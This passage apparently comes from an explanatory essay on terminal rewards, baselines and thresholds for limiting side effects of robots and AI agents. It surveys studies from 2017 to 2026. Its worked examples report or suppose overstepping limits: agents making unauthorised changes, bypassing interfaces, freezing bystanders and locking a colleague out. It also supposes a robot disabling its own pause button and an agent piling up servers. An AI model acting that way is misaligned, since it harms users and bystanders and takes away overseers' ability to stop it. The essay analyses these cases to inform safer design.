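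Suppose four future tasks are equally likely, each takes five steps, and two of them need the vase. With γ = 0.95, a task that can still be done is worth 0.77. The terminal reward is then 0.77β if the vase is intact and 0.39β if it is broken. If going around the vase reduces the robot's task reward by 0.1, the robot takes the detour whenever β is above about 0.26, without the designer having to mention the vase.

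### Keeping the way back open

An older proposal requires only that the agent can still return to where it started. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, developed it for robots in training, which often get stuck or knock things out of reach, so that a person has to put everything back. The robot learns one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. At each step:

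1. The task policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. A learned value function, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well the reset policy could bring the robot back after that action.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) is above a threshold Q_min, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the reset policy takes over.

If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the probability of returning to a starting state. The rule works much like the predictive safety filter described earlier. The starting states serve as the terminal set, and a learned estimate replaces the stored plan.

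In a small gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. In a simulation of an arm pushing a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training and needed half as many resets. However, the estimate depends on the robot's experience, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state before it has been in that state or a similar one. To reduce errors, they averaged over or compared several value networks. With only one network, the robot failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many resets.

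*Back to Base* has the same aim and uses a filter from control theory to steer the system away from unsafe regions and back to a target set. According to the paper, building such filters for general nonlinear systems with limited actions and uncertain dynamics is still an open problem.

The requirement is too strict for many tasks, such as making an omelette, because broken eggs can't be restored. A designer could instead reward the agent for being able to return, but then the agent loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce its reward any further. Their future-task reward includes returning to the start as one goal among many, so an agent that has to give up that goal still has a reason to keep the others achievable.

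### Counting what other people can do

A tall robot might leave the vase on a high shelf. Its own future tasks remain possible, but the people in the house can't reach the flowers. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore base the terminal reward on the value functions of others who may act after the agent has finished. When the agent reaches a final state s, its reward for that step is

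α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × the average of V(s),

where the average runs over the value functions V that the others might have, weighted by their probabilities. The weight α₂ sets how much the agent cares about them.

This reward encourages the agent to help as well as to avoid harm. A second version replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. A third version uses only the lowest V. In one illustration, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others to find. With the average, it moves the doll closer to most of them. With the lowest value, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the capped version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them.

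Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested two agents that each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. The agents worked at the same time, so the first agent received a share α₂ of the second agent's reward at each step instead of a terminal reward.

| Weight α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
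| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the weight α₂ is very low, the first agent leaves with the key. It would lose 1 by returning the key and save the second agent 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second go first, so the first loses 8 and the second gains 8. A little concern for others removes most of the harm here, because the harm is large and the first agent loses little by avoiding it.

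A terminal reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If the others' prospects are poor, the reward is negative and the agent gains by delaying it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a cost and some policy can finish. A fixed deadline that the agent can't move also ensures that it finishes.

### Preventing changes the agent did not cause

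Suppose a diner is about to eat a piece of sushi. Once it is eaten, no future task can involve it, so an agent with the basic future-task reward gains by taking it away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means departing from a default course of action for a purpose other than the task.

A two-state example shows how easily it arises. An object changes from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, and it can't change back. From state 0 both states are still reachable, though state 1 takes one more step. From state 1 only state 1 is. Preventing the change pays if

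F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), or F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1).

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless people are at least 100 times as likely to want state 1 as state 0.

Krakovna and colleagues address this by comparing the agent's final state s with a baseline state s′, the state the world would be in if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. Without randomness, the agent's reward for a future task is the smaller of the task's values from s and from s′. The diner eats the sushi under the default policy, so tasks that need the sushi add no reward and the agent has no reason to take it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, no policy earns more of this reward than the default policy.

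They tested the idea in five gridworlds. In Sushi, the agent passes a conveyor belt from which a person will eat. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of the way, either to the side or into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the other two, the agent collects two or three coins and can take shortcuts by pushing boxes irretrievably against walls. The table shows the average number of interferences (for Sushi) or side effects (for the others) per episode.

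| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to an earlier state failed whenever the task made returning impossible, for example because the coins disappeared. The exact calculation of future tasks ran out of memory with three coins. A neural network could handle three coins, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, down from three.

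The choice of baseline raises problems. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' capped reward uses the starting state as its baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that this can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, and instead compares each action with doing nothing for one step. But a step-by-step comparison can miss delayed damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so closing the door earns no reward. A comparison with never having left home gives the agent a reason to close it. But this kind of comparison can also give an agent a reason to put a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, unless the task reward depends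 on the vase staying safe.

Chance makes the comparison even harder. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent should accept the breakage only in those cases. To do that, it would have to know what the visitor would have done this time, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to implement that outside a simulation.

The baseline also removes protection against changes the planner did not cause, which a stabilising controller exists to provide. In the running example, with u between −1 and 1, doing nothing at 0.9 takes the state to 1.8, from which it cannot return to zero. Because doing nothing makes that return impossible, the future-task reward gives the planner no reason to keep it possible. A designer who wants this protection has to put it into the task or choose a default policy that already includes it.

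### Tests in 2025 and 2026

An assistant that helps one person can reduce another person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in a five-by-five gridworld that a bystander shared. They measured how much the bystander's actions still influenced the state three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts.

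The highest and lowest rates both came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander. The bystander lost influence in 96 per cent of layouts when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27 per cent when it tried to increase the user's influence in general. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. They also tested rewarding the assistant for both people's influence. Of 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this raised the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly.

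*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that is rewarded for the range of goals people can reach. For one person, the measure is the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities of reaching each possible goal. Because of the squaring, two goals that a person is certain to reach if they try count for more than four that they would each reach with probability one half. In a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives revised formulas from axioms and leaves the testing to a companion paper. Both versions count people's options throughout the future, so they are not purely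 terminal rewards.

Researchers who study language-model agents usually judge side effects by what the user has permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 per cent of 2,211 runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised. On ambiguous requests the figure was 38.8 per cent, although the models were instructed to ask when a request was unclear. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since been replaced by newer ones.

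The benchmark also shows a limit of terminal conditions. If two emails match a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan", an agent that guesses may happen to send the right one. The final state is then what the user wanted, but the agent had no way to know that. The benchmark therefore checks every change the agent makes as well as the result. *RLVP* (2026) applies the same principle in training by rewarding the outcome and penalising forbidden steps. On controlled administration and customer-service tasks, the trained agents broke almost no rules and still had a high success rate. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model rarely completed the task with or without it.

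### A terminal set as a hand-over condition

A terminal set can define the states in which an agent with a deadline may hand its work over to other people or systems, much as it can define where a simpler controller takes over. A programming agent, for example, might have to finish with all tests passing, no unfinished changes and a working way to restore the previous version.

Suppose the planner in the running example has no limit on u, but a weaker controller, limited to actions between −1 and 1, takes over at step 4. That controller can't recover from 4.20. The designer could add the terminal cost 31.32x² or require the plan to end between −0.66 and 0.66, where the weaker controller can use u = −1.52x.

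| Condition at the deadline | Final state from x = 1 | Cost of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 24.1 |
| Terminal set up to 0.66 | 0.66 | 29.3 |
| Terminal cost 31.32x² | 0.055 | 31.2 |

With the terminal set, the planner does just enough to make the hand-over safe. With the terminal cost, it accepts a slightly higher cost along the way to bring the state much closer to zero. That is harmless in this example, but rewarding an agent for the options it has available can give it a reason to keep collecting keys, money and access without limit. The baseline limits this because the agent never gets more reward for a future task than it would have by default.

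*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also applies the constraint before the objective. The agent may take only actions that are acceptable for the party it cares for, and it uses its own objective to choose among them. The paper contrasts this with future-task rewards, which protect the agent's own options and which the agent can trade off against its task.

### Uncertainty, thresholds and effort

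The set loses part of its advantage when the agent can't be sure of ending in it. Suppose the final state in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A plan that aims for 0.66 then misses the set about half the time. A planner that maximises the probability of ending in the set aims for zero. It would also gain from anything that reduces the error, so it no longer has a point where it has done enough.

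For an AI agent, this can mean acquiring resources. Suppose it has to leave a working copy of a database, and each server that holds a copy has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. One copy gives a 90 per cent chance of success, two give 99 per cent and three give 99.9 per cent. Each further copy raises the probability of success, so an agent that maximises this probability always has a reason to acquire another server.

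A threshold removes that incentive. If the designer requires only 98 per cent, two copies are enough. In the running example, a threshold of 95 per cent lets the planner aim for about 0.495 instead of zero. Leave No Trace uses a threshold of this kind, Q_min.

But a threshold does not forbid the agent from taking more, and extra servers may speed up its task. If it picks at random among the plans that meet the threshold, and most of them begin by taking over spare servers, it will probably take them over. The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds that an agent that aims only for a good enough result may still turn itself into a maximiser, in case it can't work out all the right strategies in advance.

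An effort penalty helps with some of this. If the penalty is 0.02 per copy, a second copy is worth having because it adds 0.09 to the probability of success, but a third adds only 0.009 and is not worth having. A designer can also combine the penalty with the threshold by asking for the lowest-effort plan that passes the threshold.

Neither measure prevents intrusions that take little effort. Leaving server failures aside, suppose a colleague has a 5 per cent chance of damaging the database before the deadline. The agent can reach 98 per cent only by locking the colleague out, which may take a single command. An agent with an effort penalty of 0.02 per command would also lock the colleague out, because it gains nearly 0.05 by doing so. A higher threshold makes this problem worse, because the agent must control more of its surroundings to meet it.

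The designer could instead set the threshold at the probability that would hold if the agent did nothing, which is 95 per cent here. This is the baseline idea again, and it needs a good estimate of what would have happened in that case. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes another approach, in which the agent aims for an expected result within a given range. If the range is 94 to 96 per cent, locking out the colleague would push the probability above it. However, the agent may also pass up harmless improvements.

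Rewarding an agent for the options people have does not reliably prevent such intrusions either. In their 2025 analysis, Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would generally leave its pause button working, but might disable it if it believed it was greatly empowering people, because it can't help anyone while paused.

### Which assumptions of the theorems hold?

The control theorems guarantee a good final state only under certain assumptions. These are a judgement about typical cases, and individual systems will differ.

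| Assumption | Robot in a plant | Software agent | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Known target | Yes | For precise requests | Rarely |
| Measurable state | Mostly | Within its own systems | No |
| Fallback controller | Usually | Where it can undo changes | Asking or declining |
| Small disturbances | Mostly | No | No |
| No people reacting | Behind a fence | Rarely | No |

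Engineers can measure how a robot arm moves, but a software agent has to predict what each command will trigger in other programs. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorised changes in 9 per cent of runs when the item they had to change stood alone, and in 22 per cent when it belonged to something larger, such as a series of meetings.

A plant robot's target is a position or a temperature. A request to a software agent can be equally precise, but people often don't know what they want from an open-ended assistant until they see it. The future-task reward avoids the need for a single known target by averaging over many goals, but someone still has to choose those goals and their probabilities. The choice matters because a uniform average gives a pointless rearrangement of the furniture as much weight as a usable kitchen.

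A software agent can often read its files exactly, while a robot with noisy sensors can only estimate its state. The models in the office tasks received the complete state of the mailbox, calendar and tickets as text and still made unauthorised changes, so accurate observation is not enough by itself. An assistant that gives advice on a career or an illness can't observe most of what its advice affects.

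In a plant, the fallback is usually to stop or hold still. A programming agent can restore an earlier version, but *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that a delivered email or a paid deposit is hard to take back. Repairs can also do damage, so *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) evaluates them partly on whether they cause downtime or other new harm. An assistant can ask the user before it acts, but this works only if it recognises when to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no version of the trained agents learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous.

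Robustness proofs show that a small enough disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a worn bearing, has a small effect. In software, one wrong character in an address can send a confidential file to a stranger, so there may be no useful sense in which an error is small. Agents may also respond to an unexpected obstacle with a very different kind of action. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that computer-use agents bypassed the interface visible to the user in about a third of tasks, mainly when they ran into difficulties.

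The control theorems and the AI proposals both make the last assumption, which fails for almost every agent that works with people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have the other agents follow fixed policies, and Yang and colleagues' bystander doesn't adapt to the assistant. If an assistant keeps blocking a real bystander's way, the bystander may find another route, complain to the user or unplug the assistant. An agent that plans for its final state would then have to predict those responses, and it could gain by influencing them.
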